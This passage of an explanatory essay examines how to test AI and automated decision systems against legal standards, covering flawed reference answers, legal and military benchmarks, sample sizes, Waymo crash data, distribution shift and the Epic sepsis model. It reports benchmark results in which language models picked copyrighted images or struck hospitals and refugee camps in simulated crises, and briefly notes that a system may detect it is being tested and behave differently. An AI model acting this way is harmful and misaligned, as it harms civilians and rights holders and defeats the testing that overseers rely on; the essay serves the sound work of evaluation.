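Suppose the benefits system is wrong in 2% of cases and, independently, the reference answer is wrong in 10%. Each answer is either "able" or "unable", so the tester records an error whenever exactly one of the two is wrong. The system is wrong and the reference answer right in 0.02 × 0.90 = 1.8% of cases, and the reverse happens in 0.98 × 0.10 = 9.8%. The measured error rate is therefore 11.6%, almost six times the true one.

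In the remaining 0.2% of cases, both are wrong. Because there are only two possible answers, they match, and the tester records a success. A system that never made a mistake would still have a measured error rate of 10%. If the agency had promised an error rate of at most 5%, no system with independent mistakes could pass this test.

The agency could try to correct the result. If m is the measured error rate and r is the share of reference answers that are wrong, the true error rate is (m − r) / (1 − 2r). With m at 11.6% and r at 10%, this gives 2%. But if r is 9%, the true error rate is 3.2%, and if r is 11%, it is 0.8%. An error of one percentage point in r, in either direction, therefore produces a fourfold range in the result. Measuring r requires better reference answers for at least some of the files, and the agency would already have used those if they were easy to get.

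Errors in the reference answers can also make the system look better than it is. The agency trained its system on its own officials' decisions, so the system may have learned their mistakes. In the extreme case, the officials are wrong in 10% of files and the system always decides as they would. Its measured error rate against more of their decisions would then be zero, but its true error rate would be 10%. This is more dangerous than a score that is too low, because a developer will investigate the reference answers after a bad score but probably not after a perfect one. The agency should get its reference answers from people who did not make the training decisions, and they should not see the system's answer before giving their own.

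### What experts count as "excessive"

This arithmetic assumes that a correct answer exists, even if the tester cannot find it. That assumption is doubtful for proportionality in war. De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable Protection*, tested how reliably people apply the rule. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who specialise in law or in the philosophy of morality and war, 234 American and Israeli military officers, and 960 American citizens. They judged how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each of two military scenarios.

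De Wijze and colleagues judged the answers by whether people in the same group converged, whether they responded to the relevant factors, and whether they resisted bias. The academics and officers responded well to the relevant factors and understood the principle in the abstract, unlike the lay participants. But neither group reached reasonable agreement. Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian deaths than American officers, and the level of agreement differed between Americans and non-Americans.

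Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, told the Israel Democracy Institute that the missing element is a coefficient, a number that would be multiplied by an attack's military value to give the permitted number of civilian deaths. The researchers had hoped the experts would help them find it, but the experts could not.

*Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2024) reports a related experiment in which 331 lawyers and legal academics judged the targeted killing of suspected terrorists. Their judgements responded to legally relevant facts, which suggests that the experts are not simply guessing. So experts may agree on which facts should make an attack harder to justify while disagreeing about where the limit lies.

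A tester could write two scenarios that differ only in the value of the target. The reference answer would be that the system must not accept more civilian deaths for the less valuable one. The tester would not have to set a rate for weighing civilian deaths against military value. A system that fails is not applying the rule, but passing proves little, because a system that accepted 500 deaths to destroy a truck and 400 to destroy a bicycle would also pass.

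The "reasonable commander" test still has meaning despite this disagreement. JINSA points out that "excessive" suggests harm that outweighs the advantage by much more than a slight amount, so the rule leaves commanders some discretion, and two of them could give different answers that are both lawful. But some of the academics and officers in the experiment may have accepted a number of deaths that a court would call excessive, and a survey of opinions cannot show which ones did. Real commanders also have legal advisers and standing orders, so their decisions may vary less than the survey answers.

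Some scholars have responded by focusing less on the number. The law professor Amichai Cohen told the Israel Democracy Institute that the principle should focus on the process before an attack and on investigating the harm afterwards. The follow-up article *In Bello Proportionality* argues that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance, and suggests using virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character of the person acting. Cohen's approach is easier to apply to a machine because a tester can check whether a system looked for civilians and considered other ways to attack, but a system could complete every step and still recommend killing far too many people.

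### What legal benchmarks measure

Researchers have recently built several benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems) that score language models against the law. The results are often alarming, but their value as evidence about compliance depends on where the reference answers came from.

The most secure reference answers are in a benchmark on copyright. *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tested 11 models on choosing pictures for a website, merchandise or a pitch to investors. Half of the 200 images were public-domain photographs from the US National Park Service, and half came from a commercial picture library. The images looked alike, but the data attached to each file showed its copyright status. The models chose a protected image in about 38% to 50% of runs when the request did not mention copyright, and in about 10% to 25% when they were told to respect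 it.

These scores come close to measuring compliance, because an American statute puts works by the federal government in the public domain. Hui and colleagues made the answers this clear by leaving out every case with a plausible defence of fair use, which is the part of copyright law that takes the most judgement. Their benchmark mainly tests whether a model checks the copyright information. In a sample of 100 violations, about 45% occurred because the model never opened it. The reference answers still assume that the user has not bought a licence, and a copyright notice does not show whether the user has. Some models reasoned that the user must already have the rights to any picture in the project folder, which would be a correct defence if the user had bought a licence.

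*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covered more law, with less certain answers. The researchers wrote 60 ordinary requests to an AI assistant at a European organisation and reworded them to make 600. These fell into six areas, including data protection, competition and discrimination, and the assistant could carry out each request lawfully or unlawfully. A program compared the assistant's actions with a rubric that cites EU legislation. The seven models tested acted lawfully in 38.1% to 55.3% of the trials that counted. The paper's text gives the gap between best and worst as 27.4 points, but the figures in its results table give 17.2.

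A citation shows which provision is relevant, but not that a court would apply it to these facts as the rubric does. The score therefore measures agreement with one reading of EU law. That reading may well be right, and independent lawyers could test it by labelling the same requests without seeing the rubric. Lichkovski and colleagues also discarded trials in which the model did not use the necessary tool, which left only about 30% of trials in the worst-affected category after the rewording. This would have excluded any trial in which the model declined to act because it noticed a legal problem.

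*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examines the choice of military targets. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises, and in each one a single model played six countries for 14 turns. The 30 available actions included strikes on five kinds of civilian target, such as a hospital and a refugee camp. Gemini-2.5 struck at least one civilian target in 16.7% of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third, and LLaMA-3.1 in 66.7%.

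Drinkall says that the benchmark does not compare models with objectively correct answers, and it has no human baseline. Some of its results are still good evidence about compliance, because hardly any lawyer would defend bombing a refugee camp. The answer is less clear for a commercial airport, which can become a lawful target if an army uses it. The benchmark's estimates of civilian harm are much weaker evidence. It assigns each type of target a fixed number of deaths, averaged from three past events, so striking a railway station always counts as 30 deaths, whether at rush hour or in the middle of the night.

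The headline figures also depend on the denominator. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per run. Each run allowed 252 actions (six countries taking three actions in each of 14 turns), so civilian strikes were about 1.4% of the model's actions if every country used all of them. A reader who saw only this percentage would get a very different impression of the model from one who saw only the 66.7% figure for the same runs.

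In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) went furthest in trying to score legal judgement itself. They gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and asked for a plan of action in each. Three experts in military law turned the legal principles into checklists, and three language models applied these to each plan and voted on whether it complied. Compliance ranged from 31.0% for Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, to 92.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Each model's score excludes the scenarios it refused to answer.

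Li and colleagues checked AI judges against human experts on 27 scenarios. With the experts' checklists, five AI judges matched the experts' verdict 88.9% of the time on average, compared with 71.1% without them. The checklists evidently supply much of the legal judgement, so a model's score largely measures its agreement with the people who wrote them. Disproportionate force was the largest category of violation, at 38% of the total, and hundreds of academics and officers failed to agree on proportionality. Three other experts might have written a different checklist and produced different scores.

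WARBENCH also provides a real example of how faulty reference answers can distort results. The percentages that Li and colleagues report for the 27 scenarios fit a sample of 13 lawful plans and 14 unlawful ones. If that was the split, Claude Opus 4.6, acting as a judge, missed two of the 14 violations and wrongly penalised no lawful plans. DeepSeek-V3.2 missed three violations and wrongly penalised one lawful plan. The best model's measured violation rate was 8%. Its true rate would be about 9% after correcting for Claude's mistakes, but under 1% after correcting for DeepSeek's. A vote among three judges may have made fewer mistakes than either, but a check on 27 scenarios is too small to establish that. The weakest model's rate would exceed 80% with either correction, so the benchmark is much more reliable for identifying terrible models than for certifying good ones.

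All three judges were also among the nine models tested. A model that overlooks a protected site when writing a plan may also overlook it when grading plans.

### Scoring a system on contested cases

One response to disagreement is to test only clear cases, as Hui and colleagues did. The reference answers are then reliable, so any mismatch is the system's error. But the result doesn't measure how the system performs on the other cases. Suppose the benefits system is wrong in 2% of the 80 files on which the two officials agreed, and nobody scores the 20 on which they split. Its error rate over all 100 files could be anywhere from 1.6% to 21.6%. The agency could let the system decide only clear claims and send the rest to an official. But in practice two officials won't have reviewed each claim first, so the system would have to recognise unclear claims itself, and the agency would need to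 test that ability too.

Another response is to accept any answer within the range that experts give. This suits a standard that allows more than one lawful answer, as the proportionality rule seems to. But the test gets easier the more the experts disagree, and a single eccentric expert can widen the range.

When officials disagree on a yes-or-no question, as they did on 20 files, both answers fall within the range, so neither can count as an error. A system that refused all 20, along with the 10 claims that both officials refused, would have an error rate of zero. Yet it would refuse 30% of claimants, while each official refuses 20%. The agency could catch this by also comparing the system's refusal rate with the officials' rates, both for all claimants and for groups such as manual workers.

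The remaining response is to require the system to do no worse than trained people on the same files. This comparison can still rank the two correctly when the reference answers contain errors. Suppose officials are wrong in 6% of cases and the system in 2%, and a separate panel's reference answers are wrong in 10%, independently of both. The measured error rates are 14.8% and 11.6%. Both are far above the true rates, but the system still comes out ahead, and the gap shrinks only from 4 percentage points to 3.2. If the reference answers came from the same officials or their close colleagues, the comparison would favour the officials, because they would share some of the panel's mistakes.

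The result also depends on who takes part and what they are told. Hui and colleagues gave their tasks to 176 people without legal training. When nobody mentioned copyright, they chose protected images about 36% of the time, close to the best model's 38%. When told to respect copyright, they chose protected images at most 6.6% of the time in one task and never in the other two, while every model still chose them in roughly 10% of runs or more. The same model could therefore pass or fail a "no worse than people" test depending on the instructions, and a comparison with copyright lawyers might have set an even stricter standard.

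For the benefits agency, a combination would work better than any one of these. A panel of officials who played no part in the training decisions could each label a sample of files separately. The agency could hold the system to a strict error rate on the files where the panel was unanimous. On the files where the panel split, it could compare the system's decisions with those of trained officials, using kappa as well as raw agreement. It could also check that the system did not lean consistently towards refusal on those files.

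The same approach would be less useful to an army. The army could use it to reject a system that recommended plainly excessive attacks, but "no worse than a trained officer" is not a single standard for contested attacks. American and Israeli officers accepted different numbers of civilian deaths, so someone would first have to choose whose judgement the system should match.

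## How many test cases are needed

Even with perfect reference answers, a tester sees only a sample of the cases a system will decide. A bad system can look good if the sample happens to include few of the cases it gets wrong, and a larger sample makes this less likely. The calculations below do not account for errors in the reference answers or changes in the conditions of use.

### A test with no errors

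Suppose the benefits agency picks n files at random and its system decides every one correctly. If the system's true error rate is p, it gets each file right with probability 1 − p, and all n right with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper confidence bound is the highest error rate still compatible with the results. At 95% confidence, it is the value of p at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

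(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When n is more than about 30, this is close to 3/n, a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three.

To support an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence, the agency needs 299 files without a single error. Supporting 0.1% takes 2,995 such files, while the 5% in the agency's example claim takes 59. Raising the confidence requires fewer extra files than lowering the error rate. For the 1% claim, going from 95% to 99% confidence increases the number of files from 299 to 459.

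These numbers barely depend on how many claims the agency decides. A country with 100,000 claims a year and a country with 10 million both need 299 files to support the conclusion that the error rate is below 1%. But in the larger country, an error rate of 1% means 100,000 wrong decisions a year, so its minister may want a lower rate.

### Allowing for some errors

A test that allows no errors will fail many good systems. A system with a true error rate of 2% is well within the agency's 5% limit, but it would get all 59 files right only about 30% of the time. The agency can allow some errors if it tests more files:

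| Errors found | Files needed to support 5% | Files needed to support 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |
| 10 | 336 | 1,693 |

If the agency found three errors in 300 files, the measured error rate would be 1%, but the upper bound on the true rate would be about 2.6%. If the test used 336 files and allowed up to ten errors, the system with a 2% error rate would pass about 92% of the time, while a system above the 5% limit would pass at most one time in twenty.

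The agency has to set the number of files and the allowed errors before it starts. A system whose error rate was just over the limit would have about an even chance of passing at least once if the agency tested it 14 times, each time on new files. Reusing the same files after the errors were corrected would be worse, because the developer would already know the expected answers.

### When cases are related

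The formula assumes that results on different files are independent, which is often false. For example, the system may misread one local doctor's style of report, so its errors cluster in the office that receives those reports.

The intra-office correlation measures this clustering. It is 0 if files from the same office are no more alike in their errors than files from different offices, and 1 if the system gets every file in an office right or every file wrong. With m files from each office and a correlation of r, the number of independent files that the test is worth is:

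total files / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Suppose the agency tests 3,000 files, 100 from each of 30 offices, and the correlation is 0.05. The divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the 3,000 files provide about as much evidence as 504 independent ones. If the system made no errors, the agency could support a claim that the error rate is at most about 0.6%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent files would support.

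Testing more files from the same 30 offices adds little. Ten times as many would be worth about 589 independent files, and no number of files from those offices could be worth more than 600. But 3,000 files spread over 300 offices would be worth about 2,069. A test that finds no errors also can't be used to estimate how strongly errors within an office are correlated, so the agency has to take that figure from earlier tests or assume a cautious one.

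Tests of language models often have the same problem. The 600 requests in EU-Agent-Bench were rewordings of 60 originals. If the correlation between versions of the same request were 0.5, the 600 would provide about as much information as 109 independent requests.

### What a single accuracy figure hides

Suppose 90% of claimants qualify, and the system is right 95% of the time both for those who qualify and for those who don't. Out of 1,000 claimants, 900 qualify and the system wrongly refuses 45 of them. It correctly refuses 95 of the 100 who do not qualify. About 32% of its 140 refusals are therefore wrong.

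The system is 95% accurate, but almost a third of the people it refuses should have received the benefit. Of its 860 awards, only 5 are wrong. The difference comes from the base rate, the share of claimants who qualify. If only half of claimants qualified, 5% of the same system's refusals would be wrong.

Reducing wrong refusals to 5% of all refusals at the original base rate would require the system to wrongly refuse no more than 5 of the 900 qualifying claimants, an error rate of about 0.6%. Promising "95% accuracy" is therefore very different from promising that "95% of refusals are correct".

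The agency should test refusals separately, especially if the law treats a wrongful refusal as the worse mistake. A random sample of 336 files would include only about 47 refusals. It would be more efficient to run the system on many files, which takes little effort, and have the panel of officials check a random sample of its refusals. That would measure the share of refusals that are wrong, but measuring wrongful awards would require a separate sample of awards.

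### Testing each group of claimants

A random sample contains few files from small groups. If manual workers over 55, like the roofer, make up 4% of claimants, a random sample of 336 files will contain about 13 of their files. Even if the system got all 13 right, the upper bound on its error rate for this group would be about 21%.

The agency could pick more files from small groups, but each group needs almost as many files as the whole population did. Testing 20 groups with 336 files each takes 6,720 files. If three officials each spent an hour on every file to produce the reference answers, that would be about twelve years of full-time work for one person.

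Testing more groups also makes a good system more likely to fail at least one test by chance. A system with a true error rate of 2% in every group would pass each test about 92% of the time but pass all 20 only about 20% of the time. To avoid rejecting so many good systems, the agency would need even more files per group.

The opposite risk arises if the agency uses the system only for the groups that pass. If the true error rate were just over 5% in all 20 groups, there would be up to a 64% chance that at least one group passed by luck. The agency could keep this chance below 5% by requiring 99.75% confidence for each group. Each group would then need 117 files instead of 59 in a test that allowed no errors.

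No agency can test every combination of age, job, illness and language, because many combinations contain only a few people. Agencies have to choose in advance which groups to test, starting with those that discrimination law protects and those that the system is most likely to misjudge. For the smallest groups, it may be cheaper to let officials keep deciding.

### The limits of testing for very rare failures

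An ordinary test can show that a system's error rate is below 1% or even 0.1%, but some systems need much lower failure rates. For computers that control aircraft, engineers have asked for a failure probability of about one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. This is less extreme than it sounds, because small risks add up across a fleet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that a rate of one failure per billion hours would still leave about a 10% chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

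In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for such a rate. A system that meets the aircraft requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so one copy would have to run for more than a million years to produce a single failure, and 10,000 copies running together would need 114 years.

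Developers are unlikely to avoid the wait by measuring how fast a program improves as they fix its bugs and extending the trend. Butler and Finelli did this for a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% after six fixes. On that trend, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing tends to expose the most frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. A fix can also introduce a new fault, as can retraining a learning system.

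Developers could also build two systems separately and act only when they agree. If each were wrong in 1% of cases and their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only one case in 10,000. But both papers reject the assumption of independence, because a case that is hard for one program is often hard for another. Confirming that two programs almost never fail together would also take as much testing as the developers were trying to avoid. Two language models trained on much of the same text seem even less likely to make independent mistakes.

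Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If a system handled one input a day and a test took a tenth of a second, the million years would shrink to about 16 months. The benefits system is closer to this than to an aircraft computer, since it could process years of claims overnight. But an official must also check whether each answer is right, which takes much longer than a tenth of a second for a benefit claim.

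Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit their earlier argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and accept that cheap computing has made very large simulated tests feasible. They argue that the main doubts then concern the simulation and the source of the correct answers. They also reject the common reading that their earlier paper set a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. What testers can show depends on the system and on how much evidence they have the resources to collect.

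The supply of reference answers is therefore the main limit on the number of test cases for legally required judgements. A benefits agency can obtain a few thousand answers. To show that a weapon would choose an unlawful target at most once in 100,000 decisions, an army would need to test it on about 300,000 independent scenarios without an error, each with an answer that military lawyers accepted.

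### What earlier evidence can add

Testers usually start with some information. The agency may have tested a previous version of the system, or another country may already use it. Testers can use Bayesian statistics to combine such evidence with the results of a new test. They start with a "prior", which is the probability they assign to each possible error rate based on this evidence, and then update those probabilities with the new results.

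A tester who starts by treating every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely needs 298 clean files to be 95% sure that the true rate is at most 1%, one fewer than the 299 in the earlier calculation. The advantage of this method is that it gives the probability that the system is reliable, which is what a judge wants to know.

Earlier evidence can reduce the number of new files needed. If the agency's experience with the previous version justified a prior worth 200 clean files, another 98 would be enough. The 200 is difficult to justify, because the old files may be worth much less, or nothing, if the new version behaves differently.

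Littlewood and Strigini show that a realistic amount of testing adds little when the target is very demanding. If a tester starts with no opinion about a program and it runs for 1,000 hours without failing, it has an even chance of running for another 1,000. For the tester to conclude from the same test that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours, they essentially have to believe this before the test begins. Such a strong prior belief needs its own evidence, and a developer's good record provides only a little. If a developer's last ten products all met the requirement, the same approach gives the next one a probability of 11/12, about 92%, of meeting it too. This assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software.

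A prior can also count against a system. Suppose developers submit 1,000 systems for the 336-file test. Of these, 100 have an error rate of 2% and the other 900 are just over the 5% limit. About 92 of the good systems and 45 of the bad ones would pass, so a system that passed would have about a 67% probability of being good. If half of the submitted systems were good, that probability would be about 95%. A tribunal that hears a Bayesian argument should therefore ask where the prior came from and how the conclusion would change if the tester had started out more sceptical.

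### Comparing a system with people

If the standard is to do no worse than people, the tester must estimate two error rates, and the number of cases needed depends heavily on the gap between them. Suppose officials are wrong in 6% of files and the system in 2%. To have an 80% chance of showing at 95% confidence that the system is better, the tester would need about 300 files for the officials and another 300 for the system. If the system were wrong in 5%, the tester would need about 6,400 for each. Giving both the same files usually reduces these numbers, because differences in difficulty then affect both equally.

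Road driving is one of the few activities with enough data for a detailed comparison, and British law sets a standard based on human drivers. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle passes the self-driving test only if it can travel "safely and legally" by itself. The government must also publish a *Statement of safety principles* designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

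The Department for Transport published a draft in June 2026 in the consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). BIBA (2026), a trade body for insurance brokers, expects the final version to go before Parliament in 2027. The department says "careful and competent" is a higher standard than average driving, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. The Dutch vehicle authority, which is working on a similar assessment, uses a more specific standard: a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

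Crash statistics mostly describe the average driver, and showing that a driverless car is as safe as even the average driver takes a great deal of driving. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three the cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death. If there were one death, the distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

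Waymo, an American company that runs driverless taxis, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It says that is too few miles to compare deaths alone, so its most severe category combines deaths with serious injuries. It reports 95% fewer such crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The published figures imply about 3 crashes, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers.

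Three crashes are few enough for chance to matter, but even the upper bound on Waymo's rate, about 0.029 serious crashes per million miles, is about 87% below the human rate of 0.21. Evidence from a single city can be much weaker. In Atlanta, Waymo had no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles, which its table shows as a 100% reduction. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 0.35 per million miles, above the 0.22 for human drivers there.

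The comparison also depends on whether researchers count human crashes that were not reported to the police. Waymo's analysts raised the human rate for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that go unreported. Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers with this adjustment, and would have had about 74% fewer without it.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study, reached a similar conclusion by another method. The researchers read crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They counted 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75% below). In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but with only two crashes there, the true rate could be anywhere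 from about an eighth of the human rate to almost four times as high.

Teoh and colleagues also found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. This helps explain the low injury rate, but not the lower rate of crashes of all kinds. The findings apply only to Waymo, the one company that published enough mileage data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety produced the study. Its president, David Harkey, said in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

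None of these comparisons directly tests the British standard, because nobody knows how many miles careful and competent drivers cover or how often they crash. But the upper bound on Waymo's rate of serious-injury crashes would exceed careful drivers' rate only if theirs were less than about 13% of the average driver's. For crashes with any injury, the figure is about 20%. Careful drivers seem unlikely to be that much safer than average, so the data are good evidence that Waymo's cars would meet the standard for serious crashes on the kinds of city streets where they drive. The data are much weaker evidence about motorways, snow or British roads.

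The 271.3 million miles also combine driving by many versions of Waymo's software, none of which has driven nearly that far alone. Waymo says that splitting the data by version would leave too little to analyse. A regulator relying on the total has to assume that new versions are at least as safe as the old ones, and checking that assumption requires separate tests of each update.

### Why crash rates do not measure lawful driving

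The British test requires a vehicle to travel legally as well as safely, and a low crash rate is only indirect evidence of legal driving. Crash data leave out a car that runs a red light at an empty junction but include one that is hit from behind while waiting lawfully. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and Teoh and colleagues judged that its car was or may have been the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes they counted.

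The law also judges conduct on a particular occasion. Under another part of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the test is whether a person's conduct fell below what could reasonably be expected of a careful and competent driver "in the circumstances". A human driver who speeds past a school cannot show that they met this standard by pointing to 20 years without a crash. Similarly, Waymo's average would not show whether one of its cars had driven carefully on a particular street.

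The draft British principles focus on behaviour, including hazard perception, obeying traffic rules and interacting with other road users. The Department for Transport reasons that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, they will be as safe as those drivers collectively. This is plausible, but it needs checking against crash data, because a car could pass every behavioural test and still fail in a situation the examiners did not think of.

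For traffic rules, testers could count violations per opportunity. If a fleet stopped at all 2,995 red lights it approached, the result would support a red-light violation rate of at most 0.1%, provided the approaches were independent. Thousands of approaches to the same few junctions would provide much less evidence than the same number of independent approaches. Rules about appropriate speed or giving enough room to a cyclist are harder to test, because careful drivers may disagree about whether the car complied. An examiner could review a random sample of such situations from the car's recordings, including many that did not end in a crash.

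## When conditions in use differ from the test

Every sample-size calculation so far assumes that the cases in use differ from the test cases only by chance. That assumption can fail soon after a test ends. The benefits agency's test files are already old by the time a panel has decided them, and the claimants, the law or people's habits may have changed in the meantime.

### How conditions change

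The most obvious problem is that a system may face kinds of case it was not tested on. Suppose an immigration office tests a system on asylum claims from people who fled political persecution. A war then breaks out elsewhere, and most new applicants are fleeing a militia that appears in no earlier file. The legal definition of a refugee is the same, but the office has no evidence that the system can apply it to these facts.

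Sometimes the only difference is how common an outcome is. Kapoor and colleagues describe the Public Safety Assessment, a risk tool that courts in more than half of US states use to help decide whether to release defendants before trial. Its developers trained it on 1.5 million cases from across the country, but the rate of violent reoffending in Cook County, Illinois, is a tenth of the rate in those data.

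As with the benefits system's refusals, a change in the base rate changes the share of a tool's flags that are right. Suppose a tool flags 60% of the defendants who would go on to commit a violent crime and 10% of those who would not. If 10% of defendants would commit one, 40% of the flags are right, but if only 1% would, fewer than 6% are. A judge who gives a flag the same weight where the rate is 1% as where it is 10% will, at the lower rate, mostly detain people who would not have committed a violent crime.

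A tool can also be inaccurate without any shift in conditions. Kapoor and colleagues cite a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that COMPAS, another widely used tool, was only about 65% accurate. The investigation also found that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely to reoffend twice as often as White defendants. A later study found that people with no background in criminal justice predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS did.

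A change in the law can make old answers wrong even if the facts of new cases look the same. A system trained on Montana traffic cases from the 1990s might have learned that 85 mph can be reasonable on a dry, empty road. The state's highest limit is now 80 mph, so that answer would be wrong in any conditions. A court could also change the meaning of "unable to work" by ruling that officials must consider jobs done from home.

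People also adapt to a system. Suppose claimants' advisers notice that the benefits system gives great weight to the words "cannot sit for two hours", and they start asking doctors to include them. Even if no one lies, the phrase then becomes more a sign of good advice than of a serious back injury. The roofer, who applied without help, may be refused because the doctor described the same injury in different words.

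Finally, a system may behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The cars passed the legal test, but the results gave almost no evidence of how much they polluted on the road.

### How far the error rate can rise

A simple bound limits how much harm a shift can do:

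error rate in use ≤ error rate under test conditions + total variation distance

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same set of cases. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The bound follows because the error rate is the probability of one such set, the cases that the system gets wrong, so the shift can change the error rate by at most this distance. A "case" here means the file together with its correct answer, so a change in the law counts as a shift even if the files look the same.

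Suppose the benefits system has a 1% error rate on familiar claims, and 10% of new claims are of a kind that the agency never tested. The distance is 0.1, so the bound allows an error rate of up to 11%. The exact worst case is slightly lower, because familiar claims now make up only 90% of the total:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%

More testing on familiar claims hardly lowers the worst-case error rate. If the agency tested ten times as many and found an error rate of 0.1%, the worst case would still be 10.09%, and a perfect score would leave it at 10%. Two systems could give identical answers on every familiar claim, and so be indistinguishable in any such test, even if one decided all the new claims correctly and the other got them all wrong.

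Testing a few claims of the new kind is much more informative. To keep the overall error rate within 5%, the agency only has to show that the system is wrong on at most 41% of such claims. Six correct answers out of six would show this with 95% confidence, if the 1% error rate for familiar claims is taken as known. But people making the new kind of claim could still face an error rate of up to 39%, so the agency should set a separate limit for those claims.

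The bound is less useful for rich data such as text. Every claim filed next year will have a later date than any test file, so strictly speaking the two distributions do not overlap, the distance between them is 1, and the bound does not rule out the system being wrong every time. The agency has to argue that the date does not affect the system's answers but that a new illness might. That argument depends on knowledge of claims and of the system, which the bound cannot provide.

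### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and patients do better if treated early. More than half of American hospitals use patient-record software from Epic Systems, which also sells a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. According to the trade publication Healthcare Innovation, Epic based the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

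The usual measure of such a model is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic reported AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.83.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation, a test on data from a place or time not used to build the system. Across 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals, they found an AUROC of 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. It raised alerts for 18% of all stays, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Only 183 of the patients it flagged had sepsis that clinicians had failed to treat promptly.

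The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap mainly to Epic's reference answers. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said the model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that mattered to patients.

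Epic disputed the study, objecting in correspondence quoted in Pew's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* that the researchers had not calibrated the model to their own patients, had defined sepsis differently and had ignored two published studies. The objection about calibration has limited force, because moving the alert threshold or rescaling the scores would not have changed the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Retraining the model on local data could have changed it.

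Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, later tested the same model on 77,582 stays at the same hospitals and found that how well it performed depended heavily on the timing of the scores they counted. When they counted every score up to discharge, the AUROC was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47 when they also excluded scores from after clinicians began testing for or treating it. Of the patients flagged before that point, 5% had sepsis, about the same as the 4.9% among all patients, so an alert at that stage was practically uninformative.

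Performance also depended on the hospital and its patients. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled external tests covering 922,754 cases and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Almost all of the variation between sites reflected real differences rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to what any single hospital should expect.

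Epic replaced the model, but not only because of the 2021 study. The company told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022) that it had begun work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the study appeared. The new version uses an international consensus definition of sepsis, and hospitals can tune it on their own patients' records.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had found. The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. Yet in August 2025, more than four years after the Michigan study, over 100 organisations still used the old version, and 95 had moved to the new one.

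### Testing for a change of conditions

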